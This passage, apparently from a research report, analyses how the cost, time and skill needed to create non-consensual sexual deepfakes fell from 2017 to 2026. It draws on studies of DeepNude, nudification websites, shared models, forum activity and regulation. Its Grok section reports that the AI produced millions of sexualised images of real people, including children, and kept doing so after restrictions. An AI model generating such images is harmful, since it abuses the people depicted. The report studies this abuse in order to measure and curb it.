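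Quality accounts for much of the rest. The Glass Room, an exhibition about technology, trained two versions of one face swap on the same equipment, one with 200 pictures and one with 2,000. The first took 8 hours and the second 63, and the second looked better. The difference in time is three halvings, and the whole fall from March 2018 to February 2023 was only nine. Prices also vary widely with quality. On the day the Axios reporter looked, the same company offered a likeness made from a single photograph for free, one from home video for $199 and one from studio footage for $1,000.

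Lee spent $552 partly because he chose to keep the machine running for a week to get the best result he could. At the same daily rate, three days would have cost about $237. A professional might have got more for the money. Two months later, Input quoted the head of a synthetic-video company, who estimated that a highly realistic face swap needed $100 to $300 of computing, plus a lot of custom work. For the most elaborate deepfakes, production time hardly depended on the price of computing. *Why We Made This Deepfake* describes how the makers of In Event of Moon Disaster hired specialist firms to fabricate a speech by Richard Nixon. The voice alone took three weeks, mainly because the recordings were fifty years old.

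Expert help distorts the cost of the New York Times attempt in particular, because the $85.96 covers the computing but not the expert's labour. Sellers on MrDeepFakes later asked $87.50 on average. Adding that amount as a rough price for the help would double the starting cost and shorten the halving time for money from 20 months to 15.

On a given day, the choice of hardware can change how long a job takes by more than a year of progress would. One MrDeepFakes member wrote in 2019 that a job that took a day on his own computer took an hour on a free hosted one. That 24-fold difference equals 4.6 halvings, which would take 16 months at the fastest rate in the table.

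The estimates also depend on which time is counted. Lee's two weeks are calendar time, and the machine ran unattended for half of them. Mollick's machines worked for little more than two minutes. Comparing only these machine times gives a halving time of 3.1 months. The record does not show how many hours Lee himself worked on the project, but if he worked 20 hours and Mollick about six minutes, working time halved every five months. Mollick's eight minutes probably also leave out the time he had spent learning about such services. In an interview with the broadcaster NPR, published by WHYY, he described himself as something of an "AI whisperer". If a newcomer had needed an hour in all, the two main estimates of the halving time would rise from 3.4 to 4.5 months and from 6.5 to 9.6 months.

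None of these people was an unskilled actor, and none of the attempts gives a success rate like the one Mehta and colleagues measured. Robertson's and Poynter's failures are also evidence, although the formula cannot include them. A failure after two days means that person would have needed more than two days to succeed, perhaps many more. Leaving out such failures makes the early years look easier than they were and the later fall look slower.

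The choice of stories probably biases the result the other way, because reporters and academics write up attempts that surprise them. The Daily Dot covered Lee's attempt because it showed that a convincing fake was still hard to make, and Mollick publicised his because it was much easier than he expected. The shortest halving time in the table comes from comparing these two attempts. A series in which the same person tried the same task every year and reported every result would almost certainly show a slower fall, but there seems to be no such series.

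Even first-hand figures are less exact than they look. Mollick mentions 60 seconds of audio in the introduction to his account and two minutes further down. This discrepancy doesn't affect the halving time, but it is a reason not to take the decimal places seriously.

Whatever the true rate was, it could not have continued. At a halving time of 3.4 months, Mollick's eight minutes would have shrunk to half a second by December 2025, which is less time than it takes to choose a photograph. The later attempts suggest that the fall had already stopped: Arzheimer needed about 12 minutes in all, and Axios' reporter needed several minutes of filming and typing. A more sensible formula has a floor *F*, the time a person needs to decide what they want and ask for it:

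*C*(*t*) = *F* + (*C*₀ − *F*) · 2^(−*t*/*H*).

Once *C* gets close to *F*, further software progress hardly changes the total. For money, the halving time is undefined when a company gives a service away, because *C*₁ is zero. The price then reflects the company's plans for winning customers, and it can go up again.

These attempts are better evidence for when a threshold fell than for how fast. One example is making a recognisable video of someone talking, from one photograph and in under an hour. Lee's method in December 2019 missed both limits by a wide margin, and Mollick met both in February 2023. If he was right that it had been impossible a few months before, the change came in the second half of 2022 or very early in 2023. That estimate does not assume a steady rate, and an error of half an hour in Mollick's timing would not change it. It is more sensitive to the budget, because his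 two fees came to $10.99 and he would have failed under the $10 limit in the resolution criteria.

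## How expert work was packaged, and who then used it

Mollick needed only eight minutes because other people had already trained the models, paid for the servers and put an upload button on a web page. Sexual deepfakes became easier to make in the same way, so the skill required fell in steps as new products came out.

Someone using the original method had to get the face-swapping code running, collect suitable pictures, train the network and judge when to stop. A person who could not do one of these things failed altogether. If *R* is the set of tasks that a product leaves to its user, and *sᵢ* is the skill that task *i* takes, the skill threshold is

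*S* = max *sᵢ*, over all *i* in *R*.

A product lowers *S* only if it takes over the hardest task left to the user. FakeApp did the programming, but its users still had to judge their pictures and their training runs, which is where Robertson got stuck. The formula simplifies by ranking every kind of skill on one scale, but it explains how a product can save experts days of work and still be useless to a beginner.

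| Product | Date | What it did for the user | What the user still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code | Late 2017 | Supplied the method | Set up the code, collect pictures, train the network, judge the result |
| FakeApp | January 2018 | Ran the code | Collect pictures, train the network, judge the result |
| DeepNude | First half of 2019 | Came already trained | Install it and pay $50 |
| Chat bots and paid websites | Dozens by 2023 | Ran the model on a server | Find a service, send a picture, pay |
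| Shared fine-tuned models | From late 2022 | Supplied one person's likeness | Install and run a general image model |
| Grok on X | December 2025 | Put the tool, the pictures and the audience in one place | Write a request |

The table lists the products in rough order of date, but the skill they require does not fall steadily. Shared fine-tuned models need more skill than the paid websites that already existed. The models attracted people who wanted control over the result and were willing to learn.

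### DeepNude and the low bar

DeepNude's anonymous developer said he had trained it on more than 10,000 photographs of nude women, according to CNN's *A terrifying app for making any woman appear naked was killed off*. CNN reported that the website began selling the program only a few days before Vice exposed it on 26 June 2019, but The Next Web's *This repulsive app generates nudes from photos of clothed women* (2019) dates the launch to March. The first program that needed only one photo therefore arrived either 16 or 19 months after the word "deepfake" appeared in November 2017. DeepNude's makers withdrew it the day after Vice's story, saying they had "greatly underestimated" the demand.

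The program met most of the conditions for the low bar. It needed only one photograph, which already contained the woman's likeness, and Vice reported that it ran in about 30 seconds. The user had to download a few gigabytes of files and install them on a Windows or Linux computer, which many people with ordinary computer skills can do.

DeepNude missed the $10 limit because the full version cost $50. A free version printed a large watermark over the picture, but people who know a woman might still recognise her, so a lenient judge could count that version and say that DeepNude met the low bar in 2019. A stricter judge would say that it missed the bar only because it cost $40 too much, not because it required too much skill.

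The success rate is harder to establish. The Next Web's reporters tried the free version on a few pictures and found that it worked "to some degree" but failed on full-length dresses. That is too small a test to show whether half of all beginners would have succeeded, and nobody seems to have run a larger one before the program disappeared.

The developer defended himself by saying that anyone could do the same after a few Photoshop tutorials, which would mean that DeepNude changed little. But a person who has worked through those tutorials has some of the training that an unskilled actor lacks, and probably needed more than an hour to get it.

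DeepNude fell well short of the high bar. CNN's reporter thought the results were imperfect but good enough to make a casual observer gasp, though she was looking at samples the seller had chosen for its own website. The Next Web's reporters judged it on pictures they had picked themselves and were less impressed. Even the paid version put a "FAKE" stamp in one corner.

### From a program to a service

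DeepNude still had to run on the customer's computer, but chat bots and websites removed that requirement. A chat bot is a software-run account in a messaging service. The user sends it a picture and gets an altered one back. A nudification website does the same through a web page.

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, made the first systematic study of many such websites. They searched until they found no new names, which gave them 24 sites, of which 20 were still online for the final round in July 2024. They went through each site as a customer would, from the home page to deleting the account, and recorded every feature, price and warning. Two researchers examined the first ten sites independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). One researcher examined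 the other ten alone.

Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that only half the sites mentioned that the user should have the subject's consent, and none checked for it. A picture cost $0.64 on average and as little as $0.06, and some sites delivered in about 15 seconds. Users of four sites never had to log in, even to pay.

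These sites easily met the low bar's conditions on price, time and number of pictures. However, the researchers thought it unethical to give anyone's picture to such a business, so they uploaded no photographs and recorded what the sites advertised. Some sites may have delivered less than they advertised.

If at least some of them worked as advertised, an unskilled person with $10 could clear the low bar by the summer of 2024 at the latest. The true date is probably earlier, because in 2023 the research company Graphika had already found 34 providers running automated services. Some websites claim to have been selling AI-generated nudes since 2018, before DeepNude existed, though sellers have a reason to exaggerate their experience.

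Packaging also made it easier to become a supplier. Five of the 20 sites sold their best-paying customers programming access. According to Gibson and colleagues, this let a buyer open a nudification site with its own name, design and prices without having a model. Many sites also paid commissions of up to 50% for bringing in new users. A forecaster who counts websites may overestimate the number of skilled teams, because several sites could depend on one model and the team behind it.

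This problem and several others make growth hard to measure. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online extremism and abuse, has counted these websites twice. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found 31 websites with almost 21 million visits in May 2025. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181, with an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Graphika's 34 providers received more than 24 million unique visitors in one month of 2023.

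The three counts show that the audience was in the millions by 2023, but they cannot give a growth rate. Traffic appears to fall slightly between 2023 and 2025 and then almost double within a year, probably because the three searches found different sites. ISD's later count included face-swapping tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors must have wanted something harmless. Someone who visits three sites in a month may also count as three visitors.

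Payments are better evidence of use than visits, since many visitors only look. Ding and colleagues cite the publication Indicator, which audited 85 nudification websites and put the market at more than $36 million. At well under a dollar a picture, that much money would buy more than 36 million pictures.

None of these studies tested whether strangers take the websites' output for real photographs, so the date of the high bar remains uncertain. Cui and colleagues found a hint when they ran a commercial detector of AI-generated images on the sexual pictures they had collected from the message board. It classified some altered photographs as real, probably because software had changed only part of each picture. The team trained a second detector to find such alterations, and it flagged 2,363 images that the commercial one had missed, out of a final total of 15,902. They had only 206 pictures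 to train and check this detector, so some of the 2,363 may be genuine photographs.

Fooling software is also different from fooling people, but two studies from 2025 tested people. Players in Roca and colleagues' study did worse than chance on photographs in which only one element was synthetic, and viewers in Kramer and colleagues' study judged most portraits made from a single photograph to be real. Both studies used harmless pictures. On this evidence, an unskilled person could probably meet the high bar by 2025, about six years after DeepNude, though perhaps not with every service or every photograph.

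### Shared models

Fine-tuned models spread expert work as small files that one person trains and many others can download. Hawkins and colleagues searched a popular model-sharing site for files tagged "Celebrity", a tag that nearly always meant the file depicted an identifiable person. They found 34,439 such files, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

That is about 430 downloads per file. Only 2,804 people had uploaded the files, so each uploader's work was downloaded about 5,300 times on average. One account had uploaded 975 files, while almost half the uploaders had shared just one.

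The researchers examined two families of image models on two sharing sites more closely. They discarded files that hardly anyone used and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. Of these, 2,083 were meant to depict real people, and 96% of those depicted women.

The almost 15 million downloads are not a count of users, and not all users wanted sexual images. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" files were tagged "sexy", and very few had a more explicit tag. But the site banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to omit such tags. The number of files used to make sexual images was therefore probably higher than the number with these tags, but lower than the total by an unknown amount.

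Downloading a file helps only if someone has already trained it on the person the user wants to depict. Among the links they collected, Cui and colleagues found 864 files for making sexual images of particular people, and 98.6% of these depicted female celebrities, covering 492 different women. The image model with the most such files accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images on the message board but only 18.2% of the images of other people. Shared files made it much easier to target someone famous, but a person who wanted to target a classmate or colleague still had to train a file or use a tool that needed only one photograph.

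Using these files also took some learning, and Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, give an idea of how people learned. They analysed 282,154 posts from another board of the same website, dating from June to November 2025. Most users were anonymous, but 172 posted generated images under a name. Of these, 71 had started out in some other role, usually as ordinary participants in the discussion, and 40 of the 71 had dealt with an "educator" before posting their first image. (Educators were users who shared guides and answered technical questions.)

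The researchers suggest that educators turn newcomers into makers. That is plausible, but the study does not report how many people interacted with an educator and never made anything, so it cannot show how much difference the help made. It does show that some people still chose to learn in late 2025, long after paid websites had made this unnecessary. Their community tended to look down on the paid products. About 30% of reactions to links for commercial nudification products were negative, compared with about 10% for fine-tuned models.

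### What an expert still charged

Before these products existed, people without the skills could hire someone who had them, and many still do. The $87.50 average price that Han and colleagues found on MrDeepFakes comes from only 58 posts, because most negotiations were private. The quoted prices ranged from $1 to $1,500. About 35% were at least $100, and 12% were at least $200.

This range reflects two different products. Cheap sellers offered quick face swaps, while expensive ones offered custom videos. Moderators warned buyers that nobody could deliver good work for $10 to $50. The $1,500 figure came from a moderator discussing a scene that he thought AI could not produce, which would have taken a visual-effects worker at least two weeks by hand. In late 2023, skilled people on the forum still saw a large gap between what software could do by itself and what a demanding customer wanted.

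Gibson and colleagues compare the $87.50 with their own average of $0.64 and describe the gap as a collapse in barriers. The ratio is 137 to 1, but it compares a custom video with a single picture. Cui and colleagues mention one current family of models for which a short clip costs about 17 times as much as a picture. At that rate, a clip would cost about $11 and the ratio would fall to about 8 to 1. Even this overstates the drop in price, because the clip lasts only a few seconds and many commissioned videos were longer.

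Experts have also kept selling their services despite cheap software. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on a large freelance site, where three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Some offered to train a custom model for the buyer. Many customers probably wanted pictures of imaginary people or of themselves to sell, so the listings are weak evidence of how many commissions were for NCII. But new sellers would hardly have kept joining if software already met all the demand.

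### Grok

A user of a nudification website still had to know such websites existed, find one and usually pay. Grok removed these obstacles for anyone already on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days after the editing feature arrived, including 23,000 of children.

That is about 190 images a minute. MrDeepFakes, the largest site of its kind, had been open for more than five years and held about 43,000 videos when Han and colleagues collected their data. Grok would have produced that many images in under four hours. The two totals are not equivalent, because a still image takes far less work than a video and "sexualised" is a broader category than nudity. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, Grok would have matched the site's total in less than two days.

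X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on 14 January. Fontana and colleagues measured something different after these changes, repeatedly sampling Grok's latest public replies from 19 February to 27 March and collecting about 2 million conversations. Grok had returned an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041.

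An AI model screened these conversations and flagged 2,643 in which the user seemed to have asked for and received a sexualised image of a real person. One researcher then checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all those screened. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

The range from 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only the doubt about those 57 cases. There is more uncertainty about what counts as intimate, which the researchers left to each labeller's judgement. Three of the researchers labelled a trial set of 200 conversations and reached substantial agreement, but still disagreed about some images. A single reviewer made all the final decisions, to spare colleagues from viewing the material.

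These figures can't show how much the January restrictions achieved, because the campaign group estimated a number of images before the restrictions, while Fontana and colleagues estimated a share of conversations after them. Fontana and colleagues' sample also covers only part of Grok's public activity and none of its private use. It does show that the restrictions did not block everything. ISD, which was tracking public requests to change women's appearance, wrote that Grok appeared to have stopped complying, but Fontana and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point because they examined what Grok had returned. ISD's counts are useful as a measure of demand, which fell from a peak around the New Year to about 33,000 requests in February and 15,000 in March.

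Fontana and colleagues' point about four steps becoming one is partly about skill, since users of X no longer had to look for a tool and seldom had to look for a photograph. It is also about publication. In the older process, a maker had the finished image in private and then had to decide to publish it and find somewhere that would accept it. Some people must have stopped there, out of shame, fear or lack of interest. On X, both the request and the reply were public, so the maker had no chance to reconsider between making the image and publishing it. The skill threshold does not measure this change, since someone who made an image in private had already crossed it. A forecast of harm would need to include this change, because an image that the target's friends and followers see at once does a different kind of damage from one that stays on a hard drive.

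### How far private people became targets

Cui and colleagues report that 55.8% of targets were not celebrities, up from 4.7% in earlier studies. That rise would fit with beginners making these images, since they would presumably choose people they knew.

Cui and colleagues' 4.7% figure is doubtful. They give no source for it, and it may well be a misreading of Han and colleagues, who looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often on MrDeepFakes and found that 95.3% were women, which leaves 4.7% who were not. Han and colleagues' introduction describes the 95.3% as "women actors and musicians", and a hurried reader could mistake that for the proportion who were celebrities.

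Han and colleagues report a figure closer to what the comparison needs. The site's celebrity-only rule required targets to have at least 100,000 followers on most of the major platforms, and 271 of the 1,942 targets (14%) fell far short. But some of these people were public figures by ordinary standards, including 38 Guatemalan newscasters with small followings. The researchers also looked up only the most frequent targets, who were more likely to be famous than the rest.

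The 14% and 55.8% figures measure different things. Han and colleagues counted people, so a star with 900 videos counted once, whereas Cui and colleagues counted pictures and videos. The two studies also defined fame differently. Cui and colleagues treated anyone with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity, so a woman with 50,000 would be a celebrity in their study but not in Han and colleagues'. This makes the 55.8% more striking, because Cui and colleagues found the higher share of private people despite defining them more strictly.

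Sorting errors matter less. Cui and colleagues used an AI model to decide who was famous, and it was right for 88 of 100 test images. If it was wrong equally often about famous and non-famous people, the true share *x* satisfies 0.558 = 0.88*x* + 0.12(1 − *x*), which gives about 58%. If all its mistakes were in the same direction, the share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%.

The share of requests that target private people depends far more on the website than on any of this. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, three-quarters of requests were for private people. On the neighbouring board, only a few months apart, Medeiros and colleagues labelled 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities and 190 as requests for private individuals, or 3% of the two combined. Part of the difference comes from method. Medeiros and colleagues read only the text of posts, so they would have missed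 someone who posted a photograph of an acquaintance and wrote "please". Most requests for images on their board had neither label. But the boards also had different customs, and regulars on one of them sometimes told requesters to send only pictures of people they knew.

Fontana and colleagues classified 22.7% of targets on X as private individuals. That figure is unreliable because the role labels assigned by their AI model matched the researchers' own labels only 52% of the time.

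Within ten months, three studies produced shares of about 3%, 23% and 56%. A forecaster would get a different trend by comparing each one with MrDeepFakes, depending mostly on the venue studied. A proper comparison would need the same site and the same definition in two different years.

The absolute numbers are more informative because they need no baseline. Cui and colleagues counted 12,615 requests targeting private people in 41 days, or about 300 a day, on one board of one website. Ordinary people were therefore targets on a large scale by early 2026, whatever their share had been before.

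The wider range of victims is weaker evidence that the skill needed had fallen than it seems. Once a single photograph was enough to make a deepfake, an expert could target a private person for anyone who asked, so the range could have widened without beginners making any deepfakes.

### Whether the makers were unskilled

Cui and colleagues found 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five items on the message board they studied. Together these accounts posted 4,981 items, a fifth of the total, and the busiest posted 780. Some account holders set rules for requests, and others used their free work to advertise paid services. At first, this activity makes it look as if experts still did the work.

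But about 91% of all posts on the board were anonymous, and nobody knows who made the other four-fifths of the items. They could have come from a few hundred regulars who left the name field blank or from thousands of people who each tried it once or twice. The study shows that a busy core existed, but not what share of the items it made.

People posted 16,876 requests on the board in six weeks, although any of them could have used a website for a few cents. The researchers could match only 22.6% of the requests to an answer. The requests show that many people hadn't made the images themselves, but this doesn't establish that they were unable to, which would mean that the threshold had not really fallen. They may have had other reasons to use the board, which was free and left no payment record. A third of the items were videos, which still needed an expensive graphics card to make at home.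 Some people also seem to have enjoyed the exchange, since asking for an image of a woman is also a way of showing her to other men.

The number of people who used the easy tools is better evidence. About 1,900 people had uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. Nudification websites have 40 million monthly visitors, although this counts people who visit several sites more than once. If only one in a hundred of those visitors made an image, that would be 400,000 people a month, more than 200 times the number who had uploaded to MrDeepFakes. Most of them probably had no training in machine learning or image editing, and they didn't need any to use the websites.

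Use of Grok was also fairly widespread. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users. Grok also had a core of heavy users, with 170 repeat users accounting for 56.2% of the cases and the nine most active for a fifth. But the other 669 users appeared only once. Some of them had probably made other requests that the sample missed, but the 669 still look much more like ordinary social network users than specialists.

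The resolution criteria require counting the people who tried and failed, but none of these studies did. The case for a success rate above one half therefore rests on how little the user had left to do. Users could still fail, because a website could take their money and return a poor picture. On X after January 2026, the most likely cause of failure was a refusal.

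## What drove the fall, and whether bans reversed it

Six developments did the most to make sexual deepfakes easier to produce, and each reduced a different part of the budget. We can judge how much each one mattered by asking when an unskilled person would have met the low bar if everything else had happened without it.

| Cause | Input it lowered most | Likely history without it |
|---|---|---|
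| General pretraining | Pictures of the target | Low bar at about the same date, high bar years later |
| Cheaper fine-tuning | Machine time, and some pictures | Far fewer shared files of celebrities, little change for website customers |
| Cheaper hardware | Money and waiting time | Prices a few times higher |
| Open code and weights | The seller's expertise | A later start and fewer sellers |
| Packaging | The user's expertise and working time | A hobby for people who can run code |
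| Paying customers | The effort of finding a working service | Free programs for hobbyists, few websites |

The right-hand column contains judgements, because nobody can rerun the years from 2017 to 2026, but three early cases come close to an experiment. FakeApp was packaged, but its users still had to train a network, and Robertson failed with it. Tully and Foster started from a trained network, but they had no packaged product and were security professionals. DeepNude was packaged and already trained, and it needed only one photograph. The comparison is rough because the three did different jobs, but it suggests that packaging and advance training each help little without the other. If so, the fall can't be divided into a percentage caused by each.

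General pretraining means training a network on a large, varied collection of images before training it for a specific task. It can't explain why the low bar became achievable, since DeepNude nearly met that bar in 2019 with a network trained for a single conversion. It matters much more for the high bar, because the convincing portraits that Kramer and colleagues made from single photographs came from a general model. Without such models, nudification websites would probably still exist, but their output would look more like DeepNude's.

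Cheaper fine-tuning helped people who train models and, through them, people who download those models. Someone who pays a website to alter one photograph does not need to train anything, and could have used the site just as easily if fine-tuning had remained expensive.

Hardware probably mattered least. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing per dollar of machine learning processors roughly doubled every two years. At that rate, it would have increased fivefold between December 2019 and July 2024, when Gibson and colleagues last checked nudification websites. If hardware had not improved over that period, and if computing made up the seller's whole price, an average picture would have cost about $3 instead of $0.64, still well within the $10 budget.

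Open release mainly helped sellers. DeepNude's developer built it on pix2pix, whose code was public. A determined programmer might have rebuilt the method from the published research, so keeping the code private would probably have delayed such a program but not prevented it. Openness also made help easier to find. Ding and colleagues note that the project page of a popular face-swapping program sent users to MrDeepFakes for technical support. By 2025 open weights were no longer essential, because closed models such as Grok could also make sexual deepfakes. Ding and colleagues cite reports of people using other companies' chatbots to make sexualised pictures of real women.

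Packaging was the only cause that was necessary for unskilled people to start making sexual deepfakes. No individual seller was essential, though, since dozens of services had replaced DeepNude by 2023.

Demand from paying customers explains why the websites exist better than it explains why the technique developed. Running a model for strangers costs money, and sellers advertised and paid commissions because enough visitors bought something. But the first deepfake videos on Reddit were free, and people on message boards still make them on request without charging.

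### A model of falling training costs

Pilz and colleagues offer a more general explanation of how AI capabilities spread. Their model starts with an investment of *i* dollars in computing. At date *t*, hardware converts the money into *h*ₜ(*i*) operations, and the training algorithm converts those operations into a model with performance

*P* = *a*ₜ(*h*ₜ(*i*)).

Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms become more efficient, so the same investment *i* gives higher performance *P* every year. On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve moves up and to the left. The leftward movement is the **access effect**, where a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The upward movement is the **performance effect**, where any budget, large or small, buys more performance.

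Suppose a capability appears once performance passes a certain level. A company with a huge budget reaches that level first. A medium-sized firm follows when costs have fallen far enough, and an individual comes last. By then the first company has moved on to something better, so it keeps its lead even as the old capability spreads.

Pilz and colleagues report that computing per dollar doubled every 24 months, and that the computing needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. If both rates hold, the cost of a fixed performance halves every 1/(1/24 + 1/9) = 6.5 months. A capability that costs $100 million to train would be affordable to a firm with $1 million after 3.6 years, and to a person with $1,000 after nine years.

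The lead can also shrink when those ahead reach what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. The leaders then gain nothing from greater efficiency, while everyone else continues to catch up. Software for reading handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress was worth little.

### Testing the model on people who never train one

The apparent success of a 6.5-month halving time is a coincidence. Between the attempts by The New York Times in 2018 and Mollick in 2023, the time needed halved every 6.5 months, and between those by Lee and Mollick, the money needed halved every 6.7 months. But Mollick didn't train a model, and his $11 went on fees for two services, which need not reflect the cost of training their models.

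Machine time fell much faster than the model predicts. Lee's rented computer ran for a week in 2019. At the model's rate, the same job would have taken about three hours by February 2023, but the machines Mollick used took little more than two minutes. The remaining factor of about 80 is far too large for better hardware and algorithms of this kind to explain. Most of it probably comes from skipping the training run.

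For someone who buys from a packaged service, the cost of a picture is roughly

*c* = *T*/*N* + *r*,

where *T* is what the seller spent on training, *N* is the number of pictures sold, and *r* covers the running cost and the seller's margin. Suppose that training cost $100,000 and the seller made a million pictures. Each customer's share of the training is ten cents. If training became ten times cheaper, the customer would save nine cents, and ten times as many customers would save them just as much.

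Packaging changes the date even more than the price. In the basic model, an individual waits until they can afford to train a model themselves. With packaging, they wait only until one willing seller can train or download a model and build a product around it. In the example above, a nine-year delay could shrink to the few months it takes to build a website. If the company that trained the model sells access to it directly, as xAI did with Grok, there may be almost no delay.

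In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that people can use only what they train themselves. Later in the paper, they drop this assumption and discuss two shortcuts, hosted products and the release of model parameters. For sexual deepfakes, these shortcuts explain more than the basic model does.

The model also wrongly predicts that large investors will discover new capabilities first. The first well-known sexual deepfakes came from one Reddit user, and the first one-photo program came from an anonymous developer. xAI, with a vastly larger budget, came last. Pilz and colleagues do acknowledge that some dangerous capabilities may first appear in specialised models that need little computing power, and face-swapping is a good example. Developers must also be willing to release a capability, not just able to build it. A large company could have sold a program like DeepNude in 2019,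 but doing so would have put its reputation at risk.

A performance ceiling fits this case much better. Viewers in Kramer and colleagues' study took synthetic portraits to be real almost as often as they did real photographs, so a richer developer could hardly do better at ordinary portraits. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders might use their superior models to defend against weaker ones, but that once performance reaches a ceiling, whether that works depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. Here it favours attack, because proving that an image is fake does not undo the harm.

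### Skill, search effort and legal risk

The same reasoning explains why closing services so rarely raises the skill threshold. A user can choose the easiest product available, so if *R*ₖ is the set of tasks that product *k* leaves to its user,

*S* = minₖ (max *sᵢ* over all *i* in *R*ₖ).

A ban raises the skill threshold *S* only if it removes all of the easiest products. If the 181 websites in ISD's later count were all equally easy to use, closing 180 of them would not change *S*.

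It would still make the last website harder to find. A person who has enough skill will go ahead if

*v* > *e* + *m* + π*L*,

where *v* is how much they want the image, *e* is the effort of finding a service that works, *m* is the price, π is the chance of punishment as they see it, and *L* is how bad that punishment would be. Public measures since 2025 have mostly acted on *e* and π.

MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service. The shutdown may have raised the skill needed to make elaborate videos, because the site's guides and experienced members had taught newcomers the older technique. It did not affect people using websites that needed only one photograph.

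The US Take It Down Act became law two weeks later. It makes publishing NCII, real or synthetic, a federal crime, but it does not prohibit making an image in private or supplying the software. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a reporting system, and they must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The Act makes publishing riskier and can limit how long an image circulates, but it does not change the skill needed to make one.

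Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws and found that several criminalise creating sexual deepfakes without clearly defining who the creator is. It could be the user, the app's owner or the model's developer. Minnesota's 2026 ban avoids some of this confusion by targeting nudification services directly.

Britain goes further than US federal law in restricting users. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In December 2025 the government also announced a ban on nudification tools. The separate Online Safety Act requires websites to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing non-consensual sexual deepfakes. In 2026 EU legislators also took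 up a ban on nudification tools.

A ban on tools could raise the skill needed to make sexual deepfakes if it made every easy-to-use service unavailable. That would be hard to do, because sellers can move abroad and open-weight models remain on people's computers.

X's restrictions on Grok in January 2026 did not block everything. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion piece by a campaigner against such apps, reports that both companies still offered Grok in December 2026. Virginia and Oregon had just sued SpaceX, Grok's owner, over its handling of sexualised images.

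### Forum activity after the 2025 shocks

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) tested whether this kind of pressure reduced activity elsewhere. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, a week before MrDeepFakes closed, and the researchers treated the two events as a single shock. They followed three other websites from November 2024 to September 2025: two pornography forums, which they did not name, and an anonymous imageboard.

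All three sites had sections for sexual deepfakes, AI images or requests, alongside many sections for ordinary pornography. The researchers used the ordinary sections to estimate what would have happened without the shock, a method called synthetic control. If *Y*ₜ is the number of posts in the section of interest in week *t*, and *X*ⱼₜ is the number in ordinary section *j*, the estimated effect is

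gapₜ = *Y*ₜ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*X*ⱼₜ, with every *w*ⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ *w*ⱼ = 1.

The weights *w*ⱼ were chosen to keep the gap before the vote as close to zero as possible. A persistent gap afterwards suggests that something affected one section but not the others.

To check whether the result could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the shock had happened there. They then ranked all the sections by how much worse the fit became after the vote. A section that ranks first of *N* has a *p*-value of 1/*N*.

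| Section | Average gap in posts per week | Rank | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Forum B, AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Forum B, fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Forum B, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| Imageboard, requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap on Forum A equals about half of that section's average weekly posts over the whole study. It equals about a third on the imageboard and just over a tenth in Forum B's AI-generated section. The number of new contributors also rose, by about 111 a week on Forum A and 11 on Forum B. Of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers read in the imageboard's request section, 86.1% were requests for synthetic NCII, mostly of people who seemed to be private individuals.

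Forum A's result deserves the most weight because Forum A has the clearest rules about what belongs in its section. Forum B's AI-generated section may include many pictures of people who do not exist. The imageboard had only ten sections to compare, so the test could not have given a *p*-value below 0.100, and the site had been offline for eleven days just before the vote.

But Forum A's posts began to rise above their synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the Act, or reacted to a British deadline of 16 March for websites to assess their risks under the Online Safety Act. Another possible explanation is better software. A new image model would increase posts in a deepfake section but not in ordinary pornography sections, and in a synthetic control analysis that difference would look like an effect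 of whatever event the researchers had chosen. Their conclusion that the shock caused the increases is therefore stronger than the design allows.

The study is much better evidence that the shock did not cause a large fall in activity on these sites. The law could still have had a modest deterrent effect, because improving tools could have increased activity by more than fear of the law reduced it.

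People who moved from MrDeepFakes probably account for only part of the rise. That site had 48,734 posts by late 2023, or roughly 160 a week since it opened, while Forum A alone gained 737 a week. The two counts are not equivalent, because a post on MrDeepFakes was often a finished video, while a post on Forum A may be a single picture or a link. Migration had a precedent, since MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018.

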